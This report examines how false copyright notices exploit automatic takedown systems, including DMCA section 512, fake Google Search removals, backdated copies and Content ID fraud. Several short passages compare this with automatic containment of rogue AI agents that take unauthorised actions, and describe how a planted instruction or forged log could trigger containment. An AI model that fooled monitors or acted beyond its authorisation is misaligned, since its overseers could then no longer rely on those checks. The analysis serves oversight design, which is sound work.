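# How false reports turn automatic takedown systems against innocent targets, and what this implies for automatic shutdown of AI agents

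## How automatic takedown works and how a false report can succeed

Automatic takedown means removing content, an account, a domain or a server from public reach after a complaint or an automatic match, often before anyone has looked at it. Search engines, social networks, video sites, hosting companies and domain registrars (the firms through which people register web addresses) all do it. The largest receive more complaints than any staff could read one by one, and the law often favours companies that act quickly. But anyone who can trigger such a system can use it against someone who has done nothing wrong. A false report is a complaint that its sender knows is untrue. Framing is broader and includes any way of making an innocent party appear to have broken a rule so that action is taken against them. The same problem could affect AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with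 some independence, if similar automatic measures are used to stop them when they misbehave.

### The four parts of a takedown system

Automatic takedown systems all have four parts. The first is a trigger, which may be a legal notice, a certain number of user reports, a file that matches one in a database, recorded network traffic or an alarm from monitoring software. The second is the evidence required, which may be a signed statement or just a click on a report button. The third is the action, which can range from hiding one post to disconnecting a server and every site on it. The fourth is the target's means of undoing the action, such as an appeal form, a formal objection or a lawsuit.

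Many services remove reported material before checking the report, and usually check it only if the target objects. The target then has to notice the removal, find out what the accusation was and rebut it while the material stays down.

False reports are also hard to tell from true ones. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) classifies abuse of reporting hotlines. It separates reports meant to harm a private person, as in "swatting" (sending armed police to someone's door with an invented emergency), from reports meant to clog the hotline, and both from accidents. The paper also analyses 5,164 call logs from a US government hotline on crimes by immigrants. Much of the spam was easy to spot because callers reported UFOs or played music. The paper concludes that deceptive reports resembling genuine ones may do more harm than the jokes. Someone who wants to hurt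 a particular target has good reason to send a deceptive report that looks genuine.

### Section 512, step by step

The American system for copyright complaints is the easiest to analyse because all four parts are written into a statute, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Its core is the safe harbour, which protects services from money damages when their users infringe copyright. Under the official text on GovInfo, a hosting service keeps that protection if it has no knowledge of the infringement, draws no direct profit from infringing activity it could control, and "responds expeditiously to remove, or disable access to" the material after receiving a proper notice. The statute doesn't set a deadline in hours, and the U.S. Copyright Office's public guide, *Section 512 of Title 17*, explains that the acceptable time depends on the type and size of the service.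 The guide also stresses that no service is obliged to comply with a notice, although a service that ignores one gives up the protection of the safe harbour.

A complaint under this section is a DMCA notice, and it needs six things:

- the signature of the owner or an authorised agent;
- the name of the copyrighted work, or a representative list if there are several;
- the location of the material complained of;
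- the sender's contact details;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised;
- a statement that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

The sender of a takedown notice states under penalty of perjury only that they are authorized to act. To allege infringement, they need a good-faith belief but do not have to attach proof. An owner of an American work must register it before suing, but anyone can send a notice without a registration. Section 512 does not require the service to decide whether the complaint is true.

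After removing the material, the service must promptly tell the uploader. The uploader can object by sending a counter-notice that identifies the material and states, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that it was removed by mistake or misidentification. The uploader must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service forwards a copy to the complainant and must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant reports having filed a lawsuit.

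The waiting period lasts two to nearly three weeks. If the service follows the statute exactly and the complainant neither sues nor retracts, even a groundless notice keeps lawful material offline for at least ten business days, however fast the target responds. The uploader must also swear to more than the accuser did, and an anonymous critic must give the complainant a home address.

The service also has a legal incentive to remove material. Section 512 protects it from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out not to infringe. For uploads removed on a notice, this protection depends on following the counter-notice procedure, but the service still risks far less by wrongly removing something than by wrongly leaving it up. As a result, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, platforms that handle millions of notices a day rely on automation and often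 remove material first, including when the notice is meant to drop a news story from search results.

Several notices together can take down a target's whole account as well as the listed items. To keep the safe harbour, a service needs a policy for ending the accounts of repeat infringers. Services commonly record each violation as a strike and end the account when it has enough of them. In September 2023 the public-access television station of Waltham, Massachusetts, sent YouTube three notices about fifteen clips of city meetings that a volunteer news group, Channel 781, had posted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation that represents the group in court, says YouTube removed the clips and, under its three-strikes policy, temporarily disabled the whole channel days before a local election. The videos came back two months later, after what EFF calls a lengthy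 intervention on its part.

A Supreme Court ruling may weaken the pressure on services to remove material. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Court held that an internet provider is not liable for customers' infringement merely because it knew about it, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* explains. Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026) adds that the safe harbour is only a defence, so falling outside it creates no liability by itself. Lawyers disagree about the ruling's effect. An analysis in the National Law Review concludes that the safe harbour now matters less. Perkins Coie expects most services to keep following the DMCA, and a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* doubts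 that services may now ignore notices. The ruling makes refusing a false notice less risky, but services still risk little by obeying one.

### A careless notice: the Scribd file

Eric Goldman's *A First-Hand Look at the Messy Underbelly of DMCA 512(c) Takedowns* shows how little checking a notice may get. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, uploaded a federal court order to the document site Scribd in January 2011. Scribd removed it in early February 2026 after a DMCA notice. Federal court orders have no copyright, so the notice could not have been valid.

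The notice, which concerned teaching materials, listed dozens of addresses, including that of Goldman's file. To identify the works supposedly copied, it linked to an online shop with 863 items behind a paywall. Anyone who opened Goldman's file would have seen a judge's order about virtual horses and bunnies in an online game. Goldman found no sign that Scribd had tried to deal with the problem.

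He sent a counter-notice, and Scribd's reply misdescribed the law. Scribd told him that the file could return only if the complainant withdrew the notice or failed to respond within 14 business days, and that the complainant could also say they intended to take legal action. Under section 512, only filing a lawsuit blocks restoration, but under the rule Scribd described, an accuser could apparently block it just by answering an email.

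The copyright agent who had sent the notice then wrote to Goldman and offered to retract it if he showed her the file. She explained that she searched for her clients' names and keywords, worked through the results line by line, and had most likely clicked a line above or below the one she meant. Scribd restored the document ten days after the takedown because she had withdrawn her complaint. Goldman thinks most uploaders would have given up because they lack his confidence about the law.

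Nothing in this story points to malice, so the notice was mistaken but not a false report. The notices in *Bungie v. Minor* were deliberately false. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024) recounts that the games company Bungie had a video removed after eight years on YouTube, and that its uploader retaliated by posing as a Bungie employee and issuing 96 unauthorised notices. He and the careless agent differed in what they knew, which a service cannot detect by reading only the form. No one knows how common either kind of notice is. Haynes Boone's *copyright office finds aspects of the dmca unbalanced* quotes the Copyright Office's concession that the problems are hard to quantify because takedowns are private.

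### Why section 512(f) seldom deters

Under section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes is liable for the resulting damages, including legal fees. The same goes for lying in a counter-notice. Loren (2011) wrote that few people had brought claims under this section, but that such claims could change how copyright owners behave if courts took them seriously. Claims are now more common but still rarely succeed.

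The main obstacle is the word "knowingly". Under the Ninth Circuit's *Rossi* decision, a sender is liable only if he actually knew that his claim was false, so even an unreasonable belief that it was true protects him. In *Lenz v. Universal*, the same court added that senders must consider fair use, which permits some copying without permission. According to the opinion on Justia, one judge would have applied "knowingly" to a sender who is aware that he does not know whether his claim is true. That reading might have covered a good deal of careless reporting, but the court did not adopt it.

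Channel 781's lawsuit tested the standard. An employee of the television station had read an email about fair use, watched a YouTube video on the subject and sent notices only for clips without commentary. Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* reports that on 18 August 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts held that this met the standard, even though his analysis may have been deficient. The court called the station's alleged wish to censor Channel 781 irrelevant. EFF plans to appeal and argues that a sender's belief should have to be reasonable as well as sincere.

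One argument for the lenient rule is that fair use is uncertain, and an owner who misjudges it honestly should perhaps not owe damages. According to the law firm Venable (2020), the Copyright Office proposed no change to section 512(f) in its 2020 report, apparently because it thought the courts had read the provision correctly. But the rule also protects a dishonest sender who leaves no record of what he knew.

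False claims of ownership may go unpunished. *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (Goldman, 2025) describes an October 2025 ruling in California that section 512(f) covers false claims of infringement but not false claims to own the work. The alternative is a perjury charge, but Goldman writes that prosecutors have never brought one over a DMCA notice. Courts have been inconsistent, though. Two months earlier, the same federal district granted a default judgment (a win because the other side never answered) against a man who claimed rights over all of Shakespeare's plays but owned translations of only two.

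A victim also has to find the sender, who may have used a false name or live abroad. Victims who win often do so by default, and the sums vary widely. *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (Goldman, 2026) reports two such cases. In one, a record label asked for about $120,000, and a magistrate judge recommended about $19,000, of which $360.63 was for lost streaming income. Goldman doubts that the label will collect. In the other, a court in Arizona awarded $501,000, plus $10,000 in fees and costs, over the removal of a profitable Fortnite island, a player-made area in the video game.

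Contesting a takedown is also risky. In March 2026 a California court let a section 512(f) claim proceed against a lawyer who had sent 17 counter-notices, allegedly without watching the videos. Goldman points out that copyright owners send enormous numbers of automated notices without looking at the works, and that *Rossi* excuses them. He writes that people who understand the risks of sending a counter-notice might rationally accept a bogus takedown. Section 512(f) can still be effective against an identifiable sender whose lie is documented, as in Bungie's case, but a stranger with a throwaway account has little to fear from it.

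### Three ways to frame a target

The simplest way to frame someone is to make a false statement. The accuser claims to own a work or says a page is fraudulent, and the system takes the claim as its evidence. Comparing the claim with the reported file or page will often show that it is false. Looking at Goldman's file would have been enough to do this, and a call to Bungie would have exposed the impostor.

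Planted material is harder to catch because the violation is real. Someone puts forbidden content where the target will be held responsible for it, and both database matching and careful human review will then confirm the accusation. Since closer study of the content won't clear the target, it is more useful to check who put it there and whether the target could have prevented it.

When someone forges a technical trace, the target holds nothing forbidden and the record of its behaviour is false. In IP spoofing, for example, someone sends network packets that carry another party's address as the sender. The recipient's logs then point to an innocent machine, and the recipient may honestly send an abuse report, a complaint to a hosting company or registrar that a customer is scanning, phishing or spreading malware. Checking the complainant's identity will not help, because the complainant is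 genuine. Somebody has to check whether anyone other than the target could have produced the record.

Automatic containment of AI agents raises the same problem. It means pausing a suspected system, disconnecting it or withdrawing its credentials without waiting for a human decision, to stop a rogue AI agent, one that takes actions its operators did not authorise. A monitor's alarm or an outside complaint may trigger it, and the evidence may be a log. The case for speed is stronger than in copyright, because an agent can take many actions, some perhaps irreversible, in the time a person needs to read that log. But acting that quickly leaves less time to check the accusation, so a lie, a planted instruction or a forged log entry could stop an agent that has done nothing wrong, along with whatever its users depend on it for. Section 512 gives the target of a copyright complaint a form for contesting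 it and a date by which the material should return. It covers only copyright, so whoever runs the containment would have to provide a similar form and deadline for a contained agent.

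## Fake copyright notices that remove pages from Google Search

When Google accepts a copyright complaint about a web page, it removes the page from its search results. The page stays online, so its owner may not notice until fewer people visit. In 2026 this happened twice to *Press Gazette*, a British trade publication for journalists, after it wrote about the marketing company Clickout Media.

### Press Gazette and Clickout Media

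On 25 March 2026 Press Gazette reported that Clickout Media had bought news websites and was using their good reputation with Google to promote online casinos. The trade calls this "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation, or getting pages to rank high in search results). Five days later, *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026) reported that the article had disappeared from Google, even from a search for its exact headline. A note at the bottom of the results page mentioned two copyright removals and linked to the complaints in Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests at Harvard University.

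An unnamed "private" entity sent the notice, accusing Press Gazette of copying its work word for word, pictures included. But the supposed original was a 2024 article in *The Verge*, a technology magazine that had not complained. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) points out that the Verge article was about Google's own crackdown on dubious SEO. The two articles covered a similar topic, but Press Gazette's was original reporting, and anyone who opened both could have seen that the claim was false. A similar notice got a follow-up story by the trade site Search Engine Land removed from Google Search.

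Press Gazette asked Google for comment, and by 31 March its article was back in search results. PPC Land's *Google reinstates articles exposing Clickout Media after bogus DMCA takedowns* (2026) reports that Google reversed both removals within days.

In June, Google removed another article from its search results, this one about AI-generated reporters on sports news sites that Clickout Media had bought. This time the sender of the copyright notice used the name DRF Corp. Ponsford (2026), in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, found that the supposed original was a month-old, since-deleted Reddit post about online casinos. He reported the removal on 30 June, and Google had restored the article by 2 July.

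Google did not tell Press Gazette about either removal. The publication heard from SEO professionals who were following the story, according to *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026). Google says in its published answers on copyright removals that it often does not know who owns a website or how to reach them. It notifies owners who have registered with Search Console, its service for people who run websites. In a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, claims that owners who rely on Search Console miss about 80% of the notices when many target the same pages, but he gives no data for the figure.

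Both articles were missing for only a few days, which is probably better than most targets can expect. Search Engine Journal notes that the March article returned about a day after Press Gazette contacted Google, and that most sites cannot publicise a removal the way a news organisation can. Both came back sooner than the waiting period after a counter-notice would normally allow, so Google seems to have reversed its own decision. Waugh writes that other removals can take weeks to undo, and an SEO executive told him that most people do not know how to respond to an attack like this.

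Waugh also found more than 10,000 requests in the name of DRF Corporation. Search Engine Journal explains that a notice in Lumen's archive records a request and doesn't prove that the claim was valid or that Google acted on it, so this total isn't a count of successful false reports. Nobody has established who sent the notices against Press Gazette. Techdirt says readers can work out who had a reason to want the March article gone, but that no one can say for certain.

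### Google's lawsuit against two T-shirt sellers

In November 2023 Google sued two men in a federal court in California, accusing them of sending a much larger set of false notices. Google's *Complaint* (2023) says that Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who apparently lived in Vietnam, had used at least 65 Google accounts to report more than 117,000 URLs (web addresses). Most of the pages it describes belonged to online shops selling printed T-shirts. Google believed that the men had their own T-shirt sites and wanted to remove competitors from the search results. It also suspected them of being behind notices against more than half a million other URLs. The men never answered the lawsuit, so Google's allegations were not tested at trial.

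Many of the notices were crude. The men claimed to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift and several sports teams. They also claimed to act for Elon Musk in a complaint about a shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician" on it. They sometimes typed nonsense such as "TESTTT" in the company name field. Google looked into the American addresses they gave for other companies and found family homes and unrelated businesses, whose occupants had never heard of them.

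The complaint also describes the web form for these notices, which requires a Google account and asks for the sender's name, email address and country, the location of the original work, and the URLs to remove. The sender then ticks boxes to make the statements that section 512 requires and signs by typing their name. Google rejects the signature if it does not match the name at the top of the form, but a false name passes if the sender types it the same way both times. Search Engine Roundtable mentions a notice whose sender apparently claimed to live on an uninhabited island near Antarctica.

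Google then reviews the request using both software and human reviewers. It concedes in its complaint that a fraudulent request with all the legally required elements "likely will trigger removal by Google".

One large retailer suffered the worst damage that Google describes. Between August and December 2022, the men reported more than 35,000 of its URLs. Its traffic dropped during the Christmas shopping season, and it lost over $5 million in revenue. Google lost $2 million to $3 million in advertising revenue. It eventually restored all the pages.

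Google is less clear about how many of the 117,000 URLs it removed. One paragraph of the complaint says "a significant number", while another implies that it removed them all. Google's blog post about the case, *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, says that the false claims removed over 100,000 businesses' websites. If the complaint is right, that figure must be too high, because the complaint counts individual pages and a single retailer accounted for more than 35,000 of them.

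In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment on 27 September 2024. His order permanently bars the two men from sending Google notices based on false claims of ownership. They also may not open Google accounts, use Google's products to promote their websites or harm others, or help anyone else do so.

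TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that Google did not ask for any money, and expresses doubt that the order will have much effect on other scammers. The order may also be hard to enforce against these two, because Google would have to recognise them when they open a new account, and they gave false names in every notice.

Sending a false notice costs almost nothing. Google's form is free, and Waugh found freelancers who offer to get pages removed for as little as €20 per request. Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) says that section 512(f), which makes senders liable for false claims, has "no real teeth". Google found the men behind the notices using money and account records that a small T-shirt shop lacks.

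### Backdated copies and false identities

A reviewer who compared the pages would have seen that the March notice against Press Gazette was false. A backdated copy is meant to fool even a reviewer who makes that comparison. Someone republishes the target's article on another site under an earlier date, then reports the original as the copy. The reviewer sees the same text on both pages, and the dates support the accusation.

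In November 2023, Tax Policy Associates, a British non-profit, published an article criticising a public relations firm. Google removed the article from its search results after receiving fake copyright notices. The non-profit's *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes two notices from companies that do not appear to exist. Each notice pointed to a copy of the article on another website. One copy's web address contains the date 4 November 2023, which makes the copy look older than the original, whose address contains 23 November. Tax Policy Associates sent a counter-notice and Google restored the article.

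The organisation then searched Lumen for an odd phrase from the notices and found about 180 more notices with the same text, all from companies it believes are fake. The targets of these notices included court records and news reports about alleged sexual misconduct. Sometimes several companies claimed to own the same article. At most one could have been telling the truth, and Google could have spotted the conflict from the notices alone.

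Some of the notices concerned news reports about a solicitor who had lost the right to practise. He, his old law firm and his new one all denied involvement, and Tax Policy Associates believed them, so the person who seems to benefit from a false notice may not have sent it.

Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, looked for the same technique on a larger scale. According to Lumen's summary of her 2022 study, she found almost 34,000 apparently fraudulent notices sent between June 2019 and January 2022. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) adds that they came from only 30 senders and targeted 550 domains, mostly news sites. The targeted articles generally concerned alleged corruption, sexual harassment and other misconduct by the same group of people.

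Tewari also found that the senders deleted the copies after sending their notices, so a reviewer may find nothing at the address of the supposed original by the time the target objects. The Reddit post in Press Gazette's June case was also gone, though it had always been about a different subject. An independent dated record could settle many of these disputes. Search Engine Journal advises publishers to keep a public archive copy of their pages, and Google could check such an archive for the alleged original before removing anything. A missing record would not prove fraud, since archives do not capture every page, but it would justify a closer look.

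Google has known about backdating for years. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* found hundreds of cases, and Harvard Law School says Google restored 52,000 links after the newspaper shared its findings. One fraudster had taken over a Colorado woman's abandoned blog and filled it with backdated posts in Russian, which were the basis for a notice against a Ukrainian investigation. Google told Tax Policy Associates that it uses software and human reviewers to look for signs of abuse, including backdating, but the technique still worked in 2025.

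That spring the investigative journalism group Investigate Europe reported on the gambling firm Soft2bet's links to more than 100 blacklisted betting sites. Peigné (2025), in *Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé*, counted more than 50 false notices against the story and related coverage. Some relied on backdated copies. In 39 of them the sender posed as Investigate Europe and accused its media partners, or others who had quoted its findings, of infringement. Soft2bet did not answer when asked whether it knew of the notices.

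The impersonation called for a different check because only the complainant's identity was false. The original article was genuine and correctly dated, and a partner's article might well resemble it. Google could have discovered the lie by asking Investigate Europe. Instead, it removed articles by partners in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia. The publishers objected successfully, but more false notices soon followed. Google told Investigate Europe that it generally gives information about such senders only to law enforcement.

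Repeated notices can be fairly easy to recognise in bulk. Lumen's *Takedowns* describes a 2024 campaign against articles about a Russian Olympian. Almost 60,000 requests used one of nine descriptions, which all first appeared on 14 February. Each description appeared in 7,100 to 7,400 notices. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute that houses Lumen, calls the campaign coordinated and potentially automated. Repetition alone would not prove that a notice is false, since film and television companies also automate their complaints, but it is unusual for so many identical complaints to concern news about one athlete.

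On a hosting service, backdated copies can get a whole site taken down. In 2022 a company copied several articles from Mike Burgersburg's Substack newsletter, which criticised cryptocurrencies, and accused him of plagiarism. York University recounts that Substack applied its policy on repeat infringers after he missed the deadline to reply. Substack took down the whole newsletter but later reinstated it.

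### Removals without a counter-notice

Google also receives complaints under section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans circumventing copy protection. These anti-circumvention notices target the tools for doing so rather than copies of the works. TorrentFreak's *Fake ‘U.S. Copyright Office’ Sends Takedown Notices to Google* describes a batch that arrived some months after the real Copyright Office published its 2020 review of section 512. The sender used the Office's name and claimed to act for a video industry association.

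The Copyright Office does not normally enforce copyrights, and it told TorrentFreak that it had not sent the notices. The targets should also have raised doubts, because they included TorrentFreak news articles and a page of Google's own Transparency Report. Google left TorrentFreak's articles in its results but removed several of the other URLs.

Section 512 allows a formal counter-notice, but TorrentFreak says none exists for section 1201 complaints. The affected sites therefore had no official way to appeal, and the sender of a false notice doesn't have to expect a formal reply. Unless Google notices the mistake itself, the target has to persuade it informally or go to court.

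Another weakness, unrelated to copyright, was in Google's Refresh Outdated Content tool, which lets anyone, not just a site's owner, report that a page in the search results no longer exists or has changed. In June 2025 the journalist Jack Poulson noticed that an article about attempts to suppress his reporting was missing from Google. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American organisation that defends journalists, had published it.

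According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole*, someone had reported an address that differed from the real one only in its capital letters. The false address led nowhere, so Google's software treated the page as gone and removed the real article as well. The software checked whether the reported address worked, but not whether it matched the address of the article in its results. When Google listed the article again, someone sent another request. The Foundation counted nine requests against its article and 21 against two of Poulson's between 7 May and 23 June.

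The requester did not have to claim ownership of anything or make a sworn statement. The Foundation could see and cancel the requests in Search Console, but it could not find out who had sent them, because Google does not record this.

Search Engine Journal mentions another site that lost more than 400 live articles through the tool. Google's Danny Sullivan said the owner had no way to prevent the removals. According to the Foundation, someone had raised the problem publicly with Google in 2023. Google fixed it after the Foundation asked about its own case. Google said that only "a tiny fraction of websites" were affected, but gave no number. The fix seems to work. On 1 August, two days after the Foundation published its account, someone tried the same method against that article and a related one by Poulson, and Google denied both requests.

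### How much is error and how much is fraud

Google handles far more copyright complaints than people could read. TorrentFreak's *Google’s Piracy Purge* reports 3.5 billion takedown requests in the year to February 2025, nearly 10 million a day. The figure probably counts URLs, since Google said in its 2023 complaint that it receives millions of requests a year, targeting more than 600 million URLs in total. Some of the requests concern pages that Google had not yet listed. Many come from book publishers trying to keep up with pirate libraries that keep changing web addresses.

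Waugh cites an estimate that 100 Google reviewers handle more than a million requests a day. To read them all in an eight-hour day, each reviewer would have to spend less than three seconds per request. Google says it takes about six hours on average to process a request from its web form. Software must do most of this work, but these figures don't show how often it makes mistakes.

The fullest measurement of faulty takedown requests, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), is now ten years old. It drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests that Lumen had received over six months, most of them about Google's web search. Law students and the researchers checked the sample by hand. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. In about 4%, the reported material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would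 mean about 4.5 million such requests in the whole set. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had identified the work or the copy well enough, and about 7% raised a question of fair use.

These figures mostly reflect error rather than deceit. All the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated systems, and some complained about websites that had already shut down, which is a sign of poor maintenance. A "questionable" request may also be valid, since one with a vague description may still concern a real infringement.

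The researchers looked separately at Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses sent most of the requests. Of these requests, 70% raised serious questions. But one person had sent 53% of all the requests, and hers were probably all invalid. Without hers, a little over a third would still have been doubtful.

Nova Southeastern University published an objection that news reports had wrongly applied the study's 30% figure to all takedown notices, when the study covered only those sent to Lumen, mostly by Google. The researchers had already acknowledged this limit. They also disclosed that Google had helped fund the work, and said the company had no influence on the methods or results.

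This evidence doesn't show how common deliberate fraud is, since a notice seldom shows what its sender knew. According to Search Engine Journal, it is also difficult to determine how often false notices succeed. The cases that investigators have uncovered are a small part of all removal requests. In the Nguyen case, Google alleged or suspected false reports against roughly 617,000 URLs. Even if Google was right about all of them, they would be less than 0.02% of the requests in TorrentFreak's peak year. Undetected cases would raise that share by an unknown amount.

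False reports can do a lot of harm even if they are a tiny share of the 3.5 billion. Most of that total is complaints about pirate sites, while the known false reports were concentrated on news articles and competing shops. Articles by a journalist who has angered someone with money therefore face a much higher risk than the average web page. Search Engine Roundtable's author, who says he sees complaints every day, believes the problem has grown over the past year. His evidence is anecdotal, but the Press Gazette and Investigate Europe cases are consistent with his view.

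It is also unclear how many doubtful requests Google refuses. In a 2017 article for the American Bar Association, apparently by Google staff, the company said it approved more than 97% of complaints about web search. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* puts the share of questionable requests in the 2016 study at 28.4%. If the two figures are comparable, Google was approving about nine in ten of the questionable requests. The figures may not be comparable, because one counts complaints and the other counts individual requests, but Google seems unlikely to have refused most of the doubtful requests.

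### Does the law stop Google from checking senders?

Google says Congress made the people who complain responsible for checking their claims. They know whether they own a work and whether they have licensed it, while a search engine usually does not. In its complaint against Nguyen and Pham, Google says that it often has to rely on senders' statements and that it risks losing its safe harbour if it is slow to act on a valid notice. Search Engine Journal cites the SEO writer Roger Montti's argument that the statute leaves Google little choice.

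Critics reply that Google could at least find out who is complaining. Tax Policy Associates notes that its author had to give Google a passport picture and a selfie before he could manage the information panel that appears when someone searches for his name. A sender needs no such proof to have another person's article removed. Dias told Waugh it is "bonkers" to have no process for checking a sender's identity or whether the claim is legitimate.

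The law allows Google to refuse requests, and Google regularly does so. Its published reasons include too little information about the alleged infringement, a failure to find the copied material on the reported page, signs of improper use, and fair use. Google refused a British driving school that wanted a competitor's homepage removed for copying an alphabetical list of places where the school taught. It also refused a woman who claimed copyright in her own name to hide court proceedings.

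By those standards, Google should have rejected the March notice against Press Gazette, because the Press Gazette article did not contain the text of the Verge article. Techdirt says that Google rejects more notices than most other sites do, so other sites might have been more likely to accept this one.

Checking a sender's identity raises a harder question than checking a notice's content. The statute lists what a valid notice must contain, and an identity document is not on the list. If Google ignored an otherwise complete notice because the sender would not show one, and the complaint was true, Google might lose its legal protection for that page. It would lose nothing by ignoring an impostor's notice, which is invalid because the sender must be the owner or have the owner's authority. But Google cannot tell a true complaint from an impostor's until it has asked, and the law expects it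 to act quickly. Asking is therefore risky only when Google delays or rejects a true complaint, and *Cox v. Sony* may have reduced that risk further.

Google's *Misuse Policy* already requires people who file on behalf of someone else to prove they are authorised. Google may also ask for proof of identity, and may suspend senders who repeatedly fail to provide it. People who keep filing clearly unfounded requests typically get a written warning first. If they continue, Google closes their requests without assessment for six months. In severe cases, such as fraud, it can suspend them indefinitely and without warning. The policy is undated, so it is unclear whether Google introduced any of these rules in response to the Press Gazette cases.

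These rules should work better against a careless agency than against a determined liar. An agency that files for many clients under its own name has something to lose if Google suspends it. A fraudster can claim to be the owner, which avoids the request for proof of authorisation, and can open a new account after a suspension. The policy forbids using aliases to get around a suspension, but Google has to detect them first, and Nguyen and Pham had at least 65 accounts. Suspended senders can appeal and usually get an answer within 10 business days, and most will have had a warning, whereas Press Gazette had none before Google removed its articles.

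Under the same policy, even a suspended copyright owner may send Google a complaint by post. Google's web form already requires things that the statute does not mention, such as a Google account. So Google might get around the legal objection by asking first-time senders for proof of identity on the form and accepting complaints by post from anyone who refuses.

Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a research and advocacy group, would go further to protect journalism. She told Waugh that people who complain about a news outlet should have to provide evidence of their copyright, and that Google could limit how many claims they file at once. She also wants platforms such as Meta to publish the takedown requests they receive, as Google does through Lumen.

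An identity check would make it easier to sue a liar under section 512(f), and it would have exposed the people who posed as Investigate Europe. It would do less to stop a real person with a backdated copy, because Google would still have to check the dates. Photographers and small businesses with honest complaints about stolen pictures would also have to prove who they are, and the stolen copies would stay in the search results longer while Google checked their documents.

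## False ownership claims in YouTube's Content ID and Meta's copyright tools

Someone who sends Google a copyright notice must list the addresses to remove. YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also run tools that find copies automatically and act on each one. A person who makes one false ownership claim through such a tool can take the income from thousands of videos, including videos uploaded later.

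### What a fingerprint match proves

To use YouTube's Content ID, a rights holder supplies a reference file, such as a recording of a song or a broadcast. The software turns the file into a fingerprint, a compact description of how it sounds or looks, and compares uploads with it. When an upload matches, Content ID places a claim on the video and does what the rights holder chose in advance, which may be to block the video, take its advertising income or just track its viewing figures. In 2025 rights holders took the income in over 90% of cases, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. A claim is milder than a strike because it affects the video but usually not the channel, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

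This kind of matching can show that two recordings are the same, but not who owns them. YouTube concedes in its transparency report that it can't determine whether a claimant holds the copyright. It gives the example of a news channel whose reference file included public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID found the same footage in videos from other news channels and from NASA itself, and claimed those videos for the first channel. YouTube presents this as a mistake. Similar mistakes happen when a talk show submits a whole episode that includes a clip from a guest's film. The talk show may then claim the filmmaker's official upload.

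YouTube's staff and software look for reference files like these and ask the rights holder to cut out the disputed segment, withdraw the file or request another review. If the rights holder doesn't answer, YouTube deletes the file and releases every claim based on it. These checks should catch footage that turns up in many unrelated places. A stolen recording of a little-known song is probably harder to spot, because nothing in the file looks wrong.

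An outside test suggests that unfounded claims are a problem. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and recorded how Content ID responded. It claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. The first figure is a share of videos that deserved no claim, so it does not mean that nearly half of all Content ID claims are wrong. The researchers consider the technology advanced and attribute the unjustified claims to copyright trolls, people who profit from unfounded copyright claims. They trace the imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who gets access to Content ID.

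### MediaMuv's 50,000 songs

Two men in Arizona, Webster Batista Fernandez and Jose Teran, made a living by exploiting the fact that matching a song does not establish who owns it. Teran later admitted that they created their company, MediaMuv, to steal royalties. According to the Justice Department's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties*, they falsely claimed to own more than 50,000 song titles and received about $23.4 million.

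YouTube admits only approved companies to Content ID. MediaMuv was not approved, so it worked through a trusted third-party company that had access, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison*. Small labels and single musicians could hardly get in without such intermediaries. But YouTube's check on the intermediary did not establish that MediaMuv owned the songs.

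The choice of songs also helped the scheme. Batista admitted that the pair had looked for Latin American music that nobody was yet earning money from on YouTube, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Seeks 70-Month Prison Sentence for YouTube Content ID Scammer*. The database therefore presumably listed no rival owner to contradict them. Creator Handbook's *YouTuber Gets Five Years in Prison for Stealing $23 Million* adds that MediaMuv's victims often did not know about the fraud, because they had no access to YouTube's copyright management system. The takings averaged less than $470 per title, which may have been too little to make an artist investigate.

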